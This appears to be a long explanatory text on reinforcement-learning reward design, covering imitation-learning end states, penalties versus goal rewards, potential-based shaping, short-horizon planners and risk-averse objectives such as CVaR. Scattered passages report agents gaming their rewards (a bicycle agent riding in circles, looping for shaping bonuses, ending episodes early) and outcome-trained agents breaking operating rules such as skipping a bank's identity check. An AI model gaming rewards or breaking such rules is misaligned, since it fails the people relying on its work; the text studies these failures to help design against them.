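In tasks that the agent should finish quickly, the same formula makes it delay. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent imitating the expert can return to the first state once before going to the goal. The discriminator gives almost no reward for the step back, because the expert never takes it, but the agent then earns the reward for the first step again. With γ at 0.99 and the discriminator values in the example, the expert's route scores about 1.78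 and the detour about 2.44. The expert's route would score higher only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2% of the reward for the last, and here it is 63%.

A second formula, log D, is never positive. It suits tasks where speed matters, but in a walking task the agent can lose fewer points by falling early, like the grid agent that heads for the bad exit. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's actions from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

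Kostrikov and colleagues solve the problem by giving the end of an episode its own value. They treat a finished episode as if it continued in an end state, which they mark with an extra input, and the discriminator learns the reward for that state. Ending an episode becomes attractive if the expert's episodes end in success, and unattractive if the expert stays upright while the agent falls. The same formula can then handle both kinds of task.

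They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another. People recorded demonstrations for the agent to imitate, using a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. With the never-negative reward and no value for the end state, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. The corrected method quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

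### Searching for a goal without any knowledge

The choice of reward can affect how long an agent takes to find the goal, as well as which plan scores highest. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) compares two ways of describing the same task. The *goal-reward representation* gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other action. The *action-penalty representation* deducts 1 for every action and gives no reward for the goal. Both favour the shortest route, provided that the designer discounts the goal reward, since otherwise a long route to the goal would score as much as a short one.

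Koenig considers an agent that has no model of its surroundings. It estimates the value of each action in each state, starting from zero, and always chooses the action with the highest estimate. Under the goal-reward representation, the estimates stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal. Until then, they don't show which actions the agent has already tried, so it wanders at random, and the average number of steps it needs to reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states.

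Suppose that at every point in a safe corridor, one action leads a step forward and another leads back to the start. An agent that chooses at random needs 2,046 steps on average to get through a corridor ten steps long, and about 2.1 million, roughly a thousand times as many, if the corridor is twice as long. Under the action-penalty representation, the estimate for an action drops to −1 as soon as the agent tries it, so untried actions look better. Koenig proves that the number of steps then grows at most with the cube of the number of states, as long as the world is deterministic and the agent can't get stuck. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies that bound by eight.

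Like penalties, goal rewards can make an agent search efficiently. This happens if every estimate starts at 1, because an action that doesn't reach the goal then turns out worse than expected. Matignon and colleagues' general rule compares the starting estimate with b/(1 − γ), the value of never arriving. If the estimate is higher, the agent prefers places it hasn't visited, and if the two are equal, it wanders at random. If the estimate is lower, the agent prefers familiar places and goes round in circles. In their maze experiments, agents with these lower estimates took so long that they didn't report the results.

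Koenig and Simmons (1996) show in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that an agent can search even faster if it also learns a model of what its actions do. A look-ahead planner has such a model, but it faces the same problem when the goal lies beyond its horizon and every plan scores zero.

The representation also matters near traps, such as staircases for an indoor robot. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) shows that with action penalties and no discounting, the best-scoring plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is. A trapped agent loses 1 at every step forever, so any plan that risks a trap scores minus infinity.

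Discounting removes this guarantee. With γ at 0.9, the total discounted penalty for being trapped for ever is only 10. A safe route of twenty steps has a penalty of about 8.8, while a one-step shortcut with an 80% chance of a trap has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2, so the agent takes the shortcut. It makes the same choice with discounted goal rewards, because the shortcut has an expected reward of 0.2 and the safe route has a reward of about 0.135.

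### Penalties for the path and a reward for the outcome

An agent that acts for people may need a reward for finishing its task and penalties for breaking rules. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, July 2026) describes agents that make phone calls or resolve support requests. Such an agent shouldn't call outside business hours or skip a bank's identity check. A reward for the outcome alone can't teach these rules, because breaking them often makes the task easier to complete.

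One method keeps the outcome reward and adds a program that checks every action against fixed rules. The program penalises forbidden actions and credits required ones, such as completing the identity check before asking for a change. Training compares each attempt with others at the same task, so if all of them fail, the model learns nothing from the outcome reward. The rule scores can still differ, since some attempts break more rules than others. The method normalises the two signals separately so that neither outweighs the other.

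One test of the method used TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which a model types commands into a real computer system. Over five training runs with a four-billion-parameter model, the average number of harmful actions per episode was 0.66 with the penalties and 3.71 without them. The model trained with penalties also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it hadn't simply become passive. Success rates were about 10% with the penalties and 12% without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Because both models failed most tasks, the experiment provides little evidence about whether penalties would hold back a more capable model. In simpler tests on system administration and customer service, models trained on outcomes alone broke rules in nearly every episode, while the full method kept success high and almost eliminated violations.

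Li and Shi trained a thirty-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs, with a penalty for each invalid step and no reward for finishing. The model stopped trying, and its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. The corridor formula predicts this, because an agent with nothing to gain accepts no risk. Adding a credit for progress prevented the collapse in only one of three runs. The model kept working in every run where the training signal contained no penalty.

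Li and Shi draw four rules from their experiments. The first is to penalise specific actions that a program can check, rather than a lack of progress. A penalty for each unproductive step backfires because an agent can avoid it by taking no steps. An agent can't avoid a penalty for elapsed time this way. The second rule is to keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.

The third rule is to pair each penalty with a credit for the behaviour that should replace the forbidden action. These credits can cause the looping problem that Kostrikov and colleagues describe. In one set of tasks, the researchers left the credits in place after the model had learned to comply, and its episodes filled up with too many compliant actions, so they phase the credits out.

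The fourth rule is to make sure the model sometimes tries the desired behaviour and can't earn the credit by cheating. In one test, a model had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. It never read the access file, so the credit for doing so never had any effect, and every method that relied on rewards alone failed. The model learned the task perfectly from a single demonstration.

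The rules also have to fit the task. On a benchmark of airline customer service, general rules such as "confirm before calling" made the model stop making calls it needed. Rules based on the airline's procedures avoided this, but on average they did no better than training with the outcome reward alone. The hard part was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, and the rules couldn't express that.

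### Positive values and prohibitions

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, make a broader case for positive rewards. The essay *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* describes a hypothetical AI that is penalized in training whenever it kills someone, and that learns not to kill. The essay calls even this success fragile and recommends teaching the AI to protect and help people instead.

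The argument depends on how learned habits spread. A baby first learns to drink juice that is in front of it, then to turn towards juice nearby, because turning has led to drinking, and then to approach juice from further away. Each success reinforces an earlier step, so the baby seeks out juice in more and more situations. A wish to help people could spread in the same way. But a rule against killing applies only when killing is an option, and obeying it brings no reward that could reinforce earlier steps.

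The sign of a reward matters when an agent can avoid a choice. As with the forked path, the agent then has a reason to seek out situations with a positive option and avoid those where every option is negative. If the agent has to choose, adding the same amount to every option's total leaves the best choice unchanged.

A positive reward isn't automatically safer than a penalty. Suppose a lifeguard robot finds two swimmers in trouble and can reach only one. One designer gives it 5 for each rescue, and another deducts 5 for each swimmer it fails to save. Rescuing one swimmer scores 5 under the first scheme and −5 under the second, while rescuing nobody scores 0 under the first and −10 under the second. Under both schemes a rescue scores 5 more than no rescue, so a robot already on the beach rescues someone. But if the robot can stay in its shed for a score of 0, the second scheme keeps it there.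 The first scheme brings it to the beach, but also gives it a reason to prefer that swimmers get into trouble.

The objection also assumes an agent that finds the highest-scoring policy. Training may not produce such an agent, and two reward schemes with the same best policy can teach a network different habits if rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them and penalties weaken it. Li and Shi's proof-writing model shows how a penalty can suppress useful attempts along with mistakes. But their other models learned to obey prohibitions while an outcome reward kept them working, so the results support combining prohibitions with outcome rewards more than replacing them. None of these experiments tested the essay's main claim, that the learned behaviour would last in new situations.

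A strong aversion can also keep an agent from reaching a goal it still values. *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* describes a simulated agent that is attracted to several green circles and repelled by a red one. If the aversion is strong enough, the agent never reaches the green circle whose approach passes near the red one, because the expected penalty along the way is too high. Intermediate goals can lead the agent around the red circle without weakening its aversion.

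## Reward shaping in planners with a short view

Rewarding an agent for intermediate progress can teach it to collect those rewards without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected rewards on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and wasn't penalised on the way back.

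This was an attempt at *reward shaping*, adding reward to guide an agent towards behaviour that the original reward already favours. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to a few places in a row. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. The agent can go back and forth forever, gaining a point each round trip, and without discounting this eventually earns more than any trip to the goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

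### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to each state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back loses it again. If Klassen's places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4. Going back and forth loses 2 points per round trip, exactly as it did before the shaping.

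The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through the states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on up to s_H. After discounting, the extra rewards are

γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0),

γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1),

γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2),

and so on. The first term on each line cancels the second term on the next, so the sum is

γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0).

If the path ends in a state with a potential of zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains. The same is true if the path never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γ^H then goes to zero as H grows. Shaping therefore changes the average return of every policy that starts in s_0 by the same amount, −Φ(s_0), and does not change their ranking.

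Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward (apart from rescaling) can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore needs to know more about the environment to be sure that it is harmless. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects a common misreading of the theorem. Single moves around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but the agent can't raise its total by going around the loop.

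The shaping can still change how fast an agent learns. For a simple learner that keeps a table of estimates, it has the same effect as starting each estimate at Φ(s) instead of zero, as long as the learner only compares the actions available in a state. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested this on a 25-by-25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They used the best possible potential, the true value of each state, so the best action earns a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action earns less. An agent with starting estimates of 0 soon found the goal. With starting estimates of −1 or 1, it hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. This fits Matignon and colleagues' rule that an agent with low starting estimates keeps to what it knows, while one with high estimates tries everything new.

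### The condition on final states

If an episode ends in a state whose potential isn't zero, the shaping rewards don't fully cancel, and the remainder is an ordinary reward for ending there. Suppose the designer of the ten-step corridor raises the potential by 1 for every step of progress and forgets to reset it to zero at the goal. Without discounting, an agent that reaches the goal keeps an extra 10, so the goal is in effect worth 20. The penalty at which the agent stops crossing then rises from 94.6 to about 189.

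Müller and Kudenko point out that the condition also applies to episodes that end at a time limit. Otherwise, an agent one step from the goal when time runs out would keep the 9 points it collected for getting that close. They also note that shaping can't create the incentive to reach a goal, which has to come from the original reward.

Some designers deliberately break the condition that the potential be zero at the cut-off. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that under this condition, all paths that miss the goal get the same return, however close they came. Its method therefore keeps the potential at the cut-off, which gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

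### Why a potential can't replace a penalty

A designer might try to keep an agent away from danger by giving dangerous states a negative potential. For example, the squares along a cliff edge could have a potential of −5, and all other squares 0. Without discounting, an agent that steps up to the edge loses 5 and gets it back when it steps away. It also gets the 5 back if it falls, because the fall ends the episode in a state with a potential of zero. With discounting, the loss and the gain differ slightly in size, but their discounted total is still the same for every policy.

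The potential therefore can't make an agent safer if the agent already finds the best policy. In the earlier example of a corridor with a safe detour, no potential makes such an agent take the detour, but a penalty of more than about 10.9 for a fall does. Giving the *fallen* state a potential of −20 does make the agent more careful, but only because it breaks the condition on final states. The agent never gets the 20 points back, so they act as an ordinary penalty.

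A danger potential may still make a learning agent safer during training by steering it away from the edge before it has learned what happens there. It can also change the behaviour of a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead to reach the later reward that cancels the penalty.

### A guess about what lies beyond the horizon

When a planner simulates H steps, the shaping rewards add γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0) to each plan's return. Every plan starts from the same state, so only the first term, which depends on the plan's final state, affects which plan the planner chooses. Φ(s_H) therefore works as an estimate of how much reward will follow the last simulated state.

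Reward shaping can get the agent moving in the corridor, where it froze because the goal lay beyond its five-step horizon. Suppose the penalty for a fall is 20 and there is no discounting. The designer adds w of potential for every step of progress and sets the potential to zero after a fall and at the goal. A five-step walk avoids a fall 95.1% of the time, so its expected shaping reward is 0.951 × 5w, or about 4.75w, and its expected penalty is 0.98. Waiting scores 0, so walking scores higher once w exceeds about 0.21.

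When the agent replans partway along, it would lose its accumulated potential if it fell, so each further step needs a slightly larger w. With a value just above 0.20, the agent starts walking but stops after one or more steps. At 0.22, it continues to the halfway point, where it sees the goal, and then finishes the walk.

The potential can also be too large. At the ninth step, the last state in a plan to stay put is worth 9w to the planner. Going on to the goal is worth 9.9 on average, minus 0.2 for the risk of a fall. If w is greater than about 1.08, staying put scores higher, so the agent stops after nine steps, one short of the goal. The planner cannot detect this error because it uses the potential as its estimate of the future.

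If the penalty rises to 150, a planner that sees the whole corridor waits at the start. With a five-step view and w at 2, the agent again walks nine steps and stops. It takes an 8.6% risk of a fall that the planner with the longer view would have avoided, and it still doesn't get the reward.

A planner with a ten-step horizon and w = 0.22 behaves as it would without shaping. The goal and the fall both have a potential of zero, so the agent still stops crossing when C exceeds 94.6.

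The size of any constant in the potential also matters when the view is short. If the designer adds 5 to the potential of every state except the goal and the fall, the agent in the five-step example needs a w of about 0.26 instead of 0.21. A fall now loses 5 more points, so the constant acts like a larger penalty.

### How good the guess has to be

Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, worked out when a limited horizon leaves the ranking of policies intact. In tasks where the agent only has to reach a goal, the ranking holds among all policies that get there within the horizon. In other tasks, the horizon has to be long enough that everything beyond it, including the leftover potential, is too small to reverse the order. To keep the best policy in first place, they require

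γ^H × (Φ_max + r_max / (1 − γ)) < the gap between the best policy and the second best,

where potentials lie between 0 and Φ_max and rewards between 0 and r_max.

If γ is 0.9, rewards go up to 1, potentials go up to 10 and the gap is 1, a horizon of 29 steps is enough. If γ is 0.99 and potentials go up to 100, the formula gives 528 steps, more than most planners can simulate. However, the formula covers even the worst potential within those limits, and a good potential needs a much shorter horizon.

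*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) shows that looking one step ahead is enough when the potential is perfect, meaning that Φ(s) equals the true value of each state. An agent that picks the best immediate shaped reward then follows the best policy. In the corridor without discounting, setting out later is worth as much as setting out now, so waiting ties with walking even under a perfect potential. With any discounting, walking is better.

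If the potential is wrong by up to ε, looking further ahead limits the damage. Sun and colleagues prove that a policy which looks k steps ahead from every state falls short of the best one by an amount at most proportional to

ε × γ^k / (1 − γ^k).

With γ at 0.99, the multiplier of ε is 99 for one step of look-ahead, about 9.5 for ten steps and about 1.5 for fifty. In one constructed case, the one-step planner does lose 99ε. The potential is close to the true value everywhere, but it ranks the actions in the wrong order, and the planner repeats the mistake at every step.

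In their experiments, Sun and colleagues learned the potential from an expert's demonstrations and then trained an agent to do well over a limited number of steps. The agent needed less experience than one trained without the expert and did better than one that used the same potential but looked only one step ahead.

A safety planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines a short simulation with a learned estimate of what follows. It earned much more reward and triggered its safety shield less often with a five-step horizon than with a one-step horizon. Extending the horizon to nine steps made no difference in the end. Bahrpeyma describes an extension of reward shaping to planners that can't observe their state directly, in which the potential also depends on what the agent believes about its state.

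### Designing rewards for a limited planner

A potential affects a short-sighted planner only through the last state of each plan. Chess programs similarly score the final position of a search. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) prove in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that using a potential is equivalent to scoring the last state. For every way of scoring the last state, some potential gives each plan the same score apart from the constant −Φ(s_0), and vice versa.

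They then ask whether a designer could do better with rewards that have no such restriction. They measure success by the designer's own reward but let the planner use a different one. The *optimal reward* is the reward function that makes this particular planner earn the most by the designer's measure. The designer's own reward would be sufficient for a planner with unlimited computing power, but a limited planner may earn more by that measure if it uses a slightly different reward.

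Unrestricted rewards can distinguish between plans that a potential cannot. Suppose two plans lead from the same start to the same end in the same number of steps, one through a doorway and the other along a wall. A potential adds the same total to both, but an unrestricted reward can favour the plan that goes through the doorway.

Whether this helps depends on what is wrong with the planner. If its only limitation is a short horizon, and it calculates exact averages over all outcomes within that horizon, then the true value of the last state corrects the error completely, and no designed reward can improve on that. But most practical planners also make errors inside the horizon because they sample only some outcomes. An unlucky sample can make a good action look bad. The planner also tends to overestimate its options because it picks the highest of several noisy estimates. In Monte Carlo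 tree search, the early simulations include many poor moves, which lower the average for a plan that would work if the agent carried it out properly. A score for the last state does little to correct errors that arise earlier in the plan.

Sorg and colleagues tested this in mazes of 25 squares, eight of them pits. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and both the goal and the pits sent the agent back to the start. In one experiment, each move had a 20% chance of slipping sideways, and the planner sampled only two outcomes for every action. A learning program adjusted the planner's rewards in small steps to increase the designer's reward. A second version could adjust only the scores of the last states in the look-ahead.

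The unrestricted rewards did better at every depth and brought the planner close to the best possible behaviour. When the last state was scored with its true value, a planner that looked one step ahead did better than one that looked three steps ahead, because the sampling errors added by the deeper search outweighed the benefit of a longer horizon. A second experiment removed the slipping and used Monte Carlo tree search with 100 simulations per move. The unrestricted rewards again brought the planner close to the best behaviour at every depth tested, while scores for the last state helped less as the search got deeper.

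These mazes were tiny, and the program learned a separate reward for every combination of square, action and next square, over tens of thousands of moves. A larger problem would need a more compact description of the reward. An optimal reward also compensates for the errors of one particular planner, so a designer who later gives that planner more simulations or a longer horizon may have to learn the reward again, a risk that Sorg and colleagues don't examine. A potential doesn't have this problem, because its influence fades as the horizon grows.

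### Shaping in a crowd

A danger potential can make a short-sighted planner freeze. Suppose the corridor is safe but its first eight steps pass close to people, and the designer gives those steps a potential of −2. A planner that looks ten steps ahead counts both the loss of 2 points and their later return, but one that looks five steps ahead counts only the loss, so it waits. Adding 0.3 of potential per step of progress doesn't help, because five steps earn 1.5 and the danger term still subtracts 2. If the designer halves the danger term to −1, walking scores 0.5 and the agent sets off.

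A danger term that penalizes closeness to pedestrians grows with the number of people nearby, just when the robot has the least room to avoid them. In March 2026, robotics researchers published a shaping method that weakens this term when many pedestrians are near. The method uses a potential function that decreases as the robot gets farther from its goal or closer to pedestrians, and a scaling factor reduces the pedestrian part in crowds. The robot follows a trained policy and doesn't simulate plans. The researchers trained it in a simulated arena, three metres by three, with 11 to 16 pedestrians, and tested it with up to 21.

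All versions of the robot had the same ordinary reward, which included a penalty for collisions. The figures give the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its goal without touching anyone:

| Pedestrians | No shaping | Shaping without scaling | Shaping with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 95.8 | 97.8 | 96.2 |
| 15 | 95.6 | 93.2 | 94.8 |
| 19 | 88.0 | 90.8 | 93.6 |
| 21 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 86.4 |

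Shaping gave the robot no consistent benefit at the pedestrian densities it had trained on. With 21 pedestrians, shaping without scaling was barely better than no shaping, and adding scaling improved the result by six percentage points. Each figure is an average over five training runs, each tested on 100 episodes. The advantage of scaling is plausible but not firmly established, because the runs without it varied by about seven points. The runs with scaling varied much less, by 2.5 points.

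The robot with the full method stood still less than 1% of the time at every density. The researchers compared the three versions only on safe arrivals, so this doesn't show that shaping prevents freezing. With up to 15 pedestrians, the unshaped version reached its goal safely in more than 95% of runs, so it must rarely have frozen permanently. The training or the way the robot perceives the crowd may explain the low rate of freezing better than shaping does. When the researchers changed how the robot represented nearby pedestrians, safe arrivals with 21 pedestrians fell from 86.4% to as low as 1%.

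The proof by Ng and colleagues also doesn't guarantee that this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Episodes stop after 100 steps, and the program doesn't set the potential to zero when they end. A robot that runs out of time therefore gets a higher shaped reward if it finishes close to its goal and away from people, even though this may not increase the original reward. The weight on the shaping also changes during training. Rewarding a robot for ending nearer its goal is probably harmless when it has to get through a crowd, but the collision penalty is still needed to discourage it from hitting anyone.

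## Objectives that are averse to risk

A penalty lowers a plan's score in proportion to the probability of danger, so a 10% chance of a fall lowers it ten times as much as a 1% chance, however large C is. A *risk-averse objective* instead gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability.

In the ten-step corridor with C at 20, the agent scores 10 in 90.44% of crossings and −20 in the other 9.56%. The average is 7.13 and waiting scores 0, so a planner that maximizes the average crosses. If the agent waits under another objective, the size of the penalty isn't the cause.

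### Four ways to weight bad outcomes

| Objective | Score of a plan | At C = 20, the agent waits if |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean return | It never waits |
| Mean minus variance | Mean − κ × variance | κ is above about 0.092 |
| Exponential utility | −(1/λ) × ln(average of e^(−λ × return)) | λ is above about 0.096 |
| Conditional value at risk | Average of the worst share α of outcomes | α is below about 0.29 |
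| Worst case | Lowest possible return | The risk is above zero |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and crossing the corridor has a variance of 77.8. Crossing scores 3.24 at κ = 0.05 and −0.65 at κ = 0.1. Mahajan and Seymour (2026) object in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* that variance treats good surprises as being as undesirable as bad ones. A free lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning 100 has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900, so at κ = 0.1 it scores −80 and the planner turns it down. The same planner prefers a certain fall (scoring −20) to an even chance of falling or reaching the goal (scoring −27.5), because a certain fall has no variance.

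The units of reward also matter. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the choices of a planner that averages over outcomes, but it multiplies the variance by 100. At κ = 0.05, that change alone stops the agent from crossing.

Exponential utility avoids the lottery problem because a higher return always counts as better. The planner converts each possible return x into −e^(−λx), averages the results and converts the average back into an equivalent return. In the corridor, the equivalent return is 4.25 at λ = 0.05 and −0.38 at λ = 0.1. When λ is small, the score is close to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance, but large losses soon dominate as λ grows. At λ = 0.1, doubling the penalty from 20 to 40 lowers the highest risk the planner accepts from 9.0% to 1.2%. For a planner that maximizes the average return, it falls only from 33% to 20%.

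In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) use *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.5, the planner averages the worst half of the crossings, which includes all the falls and some of the successes, and gets 4.26. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% are all falls, so the average is −20. As long as α is larger than the risk p, CVaR equals an ordinary average with the chance of a fall raised from p to p/α. The tolerated risk therefore shrinks from G/(G + C) to αG/(G + C). At α = 0.05 it is 1.7%, and a planner that averages all outcomes would need a penalty of 590 to have the same limit.

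A bigger penalty can thus imitate CVaR when the choice is between crossing and waiting safely, but not under the crumbling ceiling, where waiting carries a 13.95% risk and crossing 9.56%. At α = 0.05, both options score −20, so CVaR favors neither, whereas a planner with a penalty of 590 would cross. At α = 0.2, CVaR favors crossing, which scores −4.3 compared with −14 for waiting.

As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches *worst-case planning*, which ignores probabilities. Like an infinite penalty, this makes the agent wait if crossing carries any risk. Small values of α also require more simulations. A planner that simulates each plan 100 times and sets α to 1% bases each plan's score on only the worst run.

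### Planning for the worst model

Unlike worst-case planning, which assumes bad luck, *robust planning* guards against an inaccurate model. The designer supplies a set of models that might be true. The planner scores each plan by how well it does under the model that is worst for that plan, then picks the plan with the best score. Within each model the planner still averages over chance outcomes, so a small risk doesn't automatically make the agent wait.

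Suppose the designer knows that either the first five or the last five tiles of the corridor are worn. A step onto a worn tile carries a 5% risk of a fall, and any other step carries 1%. Under both models the chance of a fall is 26.4% and crossing scores 2.08, so a robust planner should cross. Many robust planners, however, work out the worst case separately at each step. For the first five steps they use the model with worn tiles at the start, and for the last five they use the other one. This amounts to planning for ten worn tiles, which neither model contains. The chance of a fall is then 40.1% and crossing scores −2.04, so the agent waits.

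Planners make this assumption, called *rectangularity*, to keep the computation manageable. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the worst case as an opponent in a game. Under rectangularity, the opponent minimises each state's value independently, just as the planner maximises it, so the standard step-by-step algorithms work again.

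The result can depend on how much freedom the opponent has. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, and a second action reverses the two probabilities. If the opponent must use the same p for both actions, an agent that picks between them with equal probability reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. But if the opponent may choose a different p for each action, it can make both lead to the bad state, and no policy can guarantee any chance of reaching the good one. Grand-Clément notes that when the actions share p, the best policy may have to be random, which is never necessary when the model is known.

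Grand-Clément also covers sets that limit the opponent across states. One family, "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", caps the number of times the model can depart from its normal values. If at most two of the ten tiles can be worn, the worst chance of a fall is 16.7% and crossing scores 4.98. Another family, the *r-rectangular* sets, builds all the transition probabilities from a few shared factors. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calculated the worst case of one policy under a factor-based set and under a set that varies freely from state to state. At three levels of uncertainty, the factor-based estimates were 10–13% higher, and so less pessimistic: 50.26, 41.74 and 35.63, compared with 45.75, 37.37 and 31.51.

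Planners can still compute quickly with factor-based sets. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that a planner can solve problems with these sets as if every combination of state and action had its own model. The extra freedom doesn't help the opponent, because the worst version of a factor is the same wherever that factor appears. Any narrower set gives a weaker guarantee, however. A plan that allowed for two worn tiles has no guarantee if three turn out to be worn.

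Greenberg and colleagues note that CVaR is a form of robust planning. The planner prepares for any model that makes a course of events up to 1/α times as likely as the original model does. At α = 0.3, it treats the 9.56% risk in the corridor as 31.9%. The result depends heavily on whether that factor applies once to the whole run or again at every step.

### Plans that the agent abandons midway

A planner that maximizes its average return over the whole task has no reason to change its plan unless it gets new information about the model. If its best plan includes climbing a wall when a gate is locked, climbing is still the best choice once the agent finds the gate locked. Under CVaR, climbing may no longer be the best choice at that point, even though the original plan included it.

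Suppose an agent can stay at home for a score of 3 or walk to a gate with a goal worth 10 behind it. The gate is open 80% of the time. If it is locked, the agent can turn back for a score of 0 or climb the wall, with an 80% chance of reaching the goal and a 20% chance of a fall worth −20. The planner uses α = 0.25, so it judges a plan by the average of its worst quarter of outcomes. At home, it calculates that a plan to climb if necessary leads to a fall only 4% of the time and that the worst quarter averages 5.2. This is better than 3, so the agent sets out. If the gate is locked, the planner calculates again. The worst quarter of outcomes from climbing now consists mostly of falls and averages −14, which is worse than 0, so the agent turns back.

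Over many trips, this agent gets 0 on a fifth and 10 on the rest. The worst quarter of trips averages 2, so the agent would have done better by its own measure if it had stayed at home. Mean minus variance has the same fault, since at κ = 0.04 the agent also sets out intending to climb and then turns back.

In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) call this version *fixed* CVaR because the planner reapplies the same α at every decision. They compare it with two versions that are consistent over time.

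*Precommitted* CVaR keeps judging outcomes from the starting point and adjusts α along the way. The agent meets a locked gate on 20% of trips, all of which fall in the worst quarter. At a locked gate α therefore rises to 1, which is ordinary averaging, and climbing averages 4 compared with 0 for turning back. At an open gate, α would drop to about 0.06. The agent takes more risk after bad luck and less after good luck, so it has to keep track of its luck so far. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, with a 5% chance of disaster at each step, α falls from 0.30 to 0.26 and then to 0.22 as the agent survives.

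*Nested* CVaR works backwards from the end, applying the same α to the value of each stage. In the gate example, it accounts for the agent turning back at a locked gate and values the trip at 2, so the agent stays at home. The agent never starts a plan that it won't finish, but it also gives up the plan worth 5.2.

Nesting can compound caution, as it did with the ten worn tiles. Gagne and Dayan describe a chain of stages, each with a 90% chance of a reward of 1 and a 10% chance of a loss of 1. At α = 0.15, a single stage has a CVaR of −0.33. A nested planner adds up the stages' CVaRs, so it scores ten stages at −3.33. But ten losses in a row almost never happen, and the worst 15% of complete runs still average a gain of 4.87. If waiting scored 0, the nested planner would wait instead of taking that gain.

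Gagne and Dayan also simulated an agent crossing a grid past a lava pit, with random slips. For the same α, the nested planner was by far the most cautious and went to the top of the grid before crossing. The precommitted planner started on a riskier path, then stayed further from the pit towards the end.

In the corridor, however, nesting makes the agent slightly *less* cautious. It raises the risk of each step from 1% to 1%/α, and the agent freezes when α is below about 0.25 instead of 0.29. At α = 0.1, ten separate risks of 10% combine to 65%, because the agent can fall only once, while multiplying the total risk by ten gives 95.6%. Mahajan and Seymour mention similar early results by Sui and colleagues from a model of the balloon task, in which people earn money with each pump of a virtual balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts. In a single trial, precommitted CVaR was more risk-averse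 than nested CVaR at the same nominal α. The results may be similar because a burst ends the trial just as a fall ends the crossing. A designer therefore can't assume that one version is always safer.

Exponential utility avoids the inconsistency if the designer doesn't discount rewards. The agent's past gains and losses multiply the e^(−λ × return) term of every remaining option by the same factor, so they don't change the ranking.

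### Learning only from the worst runs

A planner can simulate each plan separately and compare their worst runs. An agent that learns from experience usually pools runs from different behaviors. If it trains only on the worst of these runs, it may never learn from its successes.

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze with a short route and a long one. The agent earns 16 for reaching the target and loses 1 per step, up to 32. On the short route, it has a 20% chance of meeting a guard, who demands a payment that varies widely around an average of 32. The payment averages 6.4 over all short-route trips, and the short route has the higher average return. But in the worst 5% of those trips the payment averages about 76, so an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05 should take the long route.

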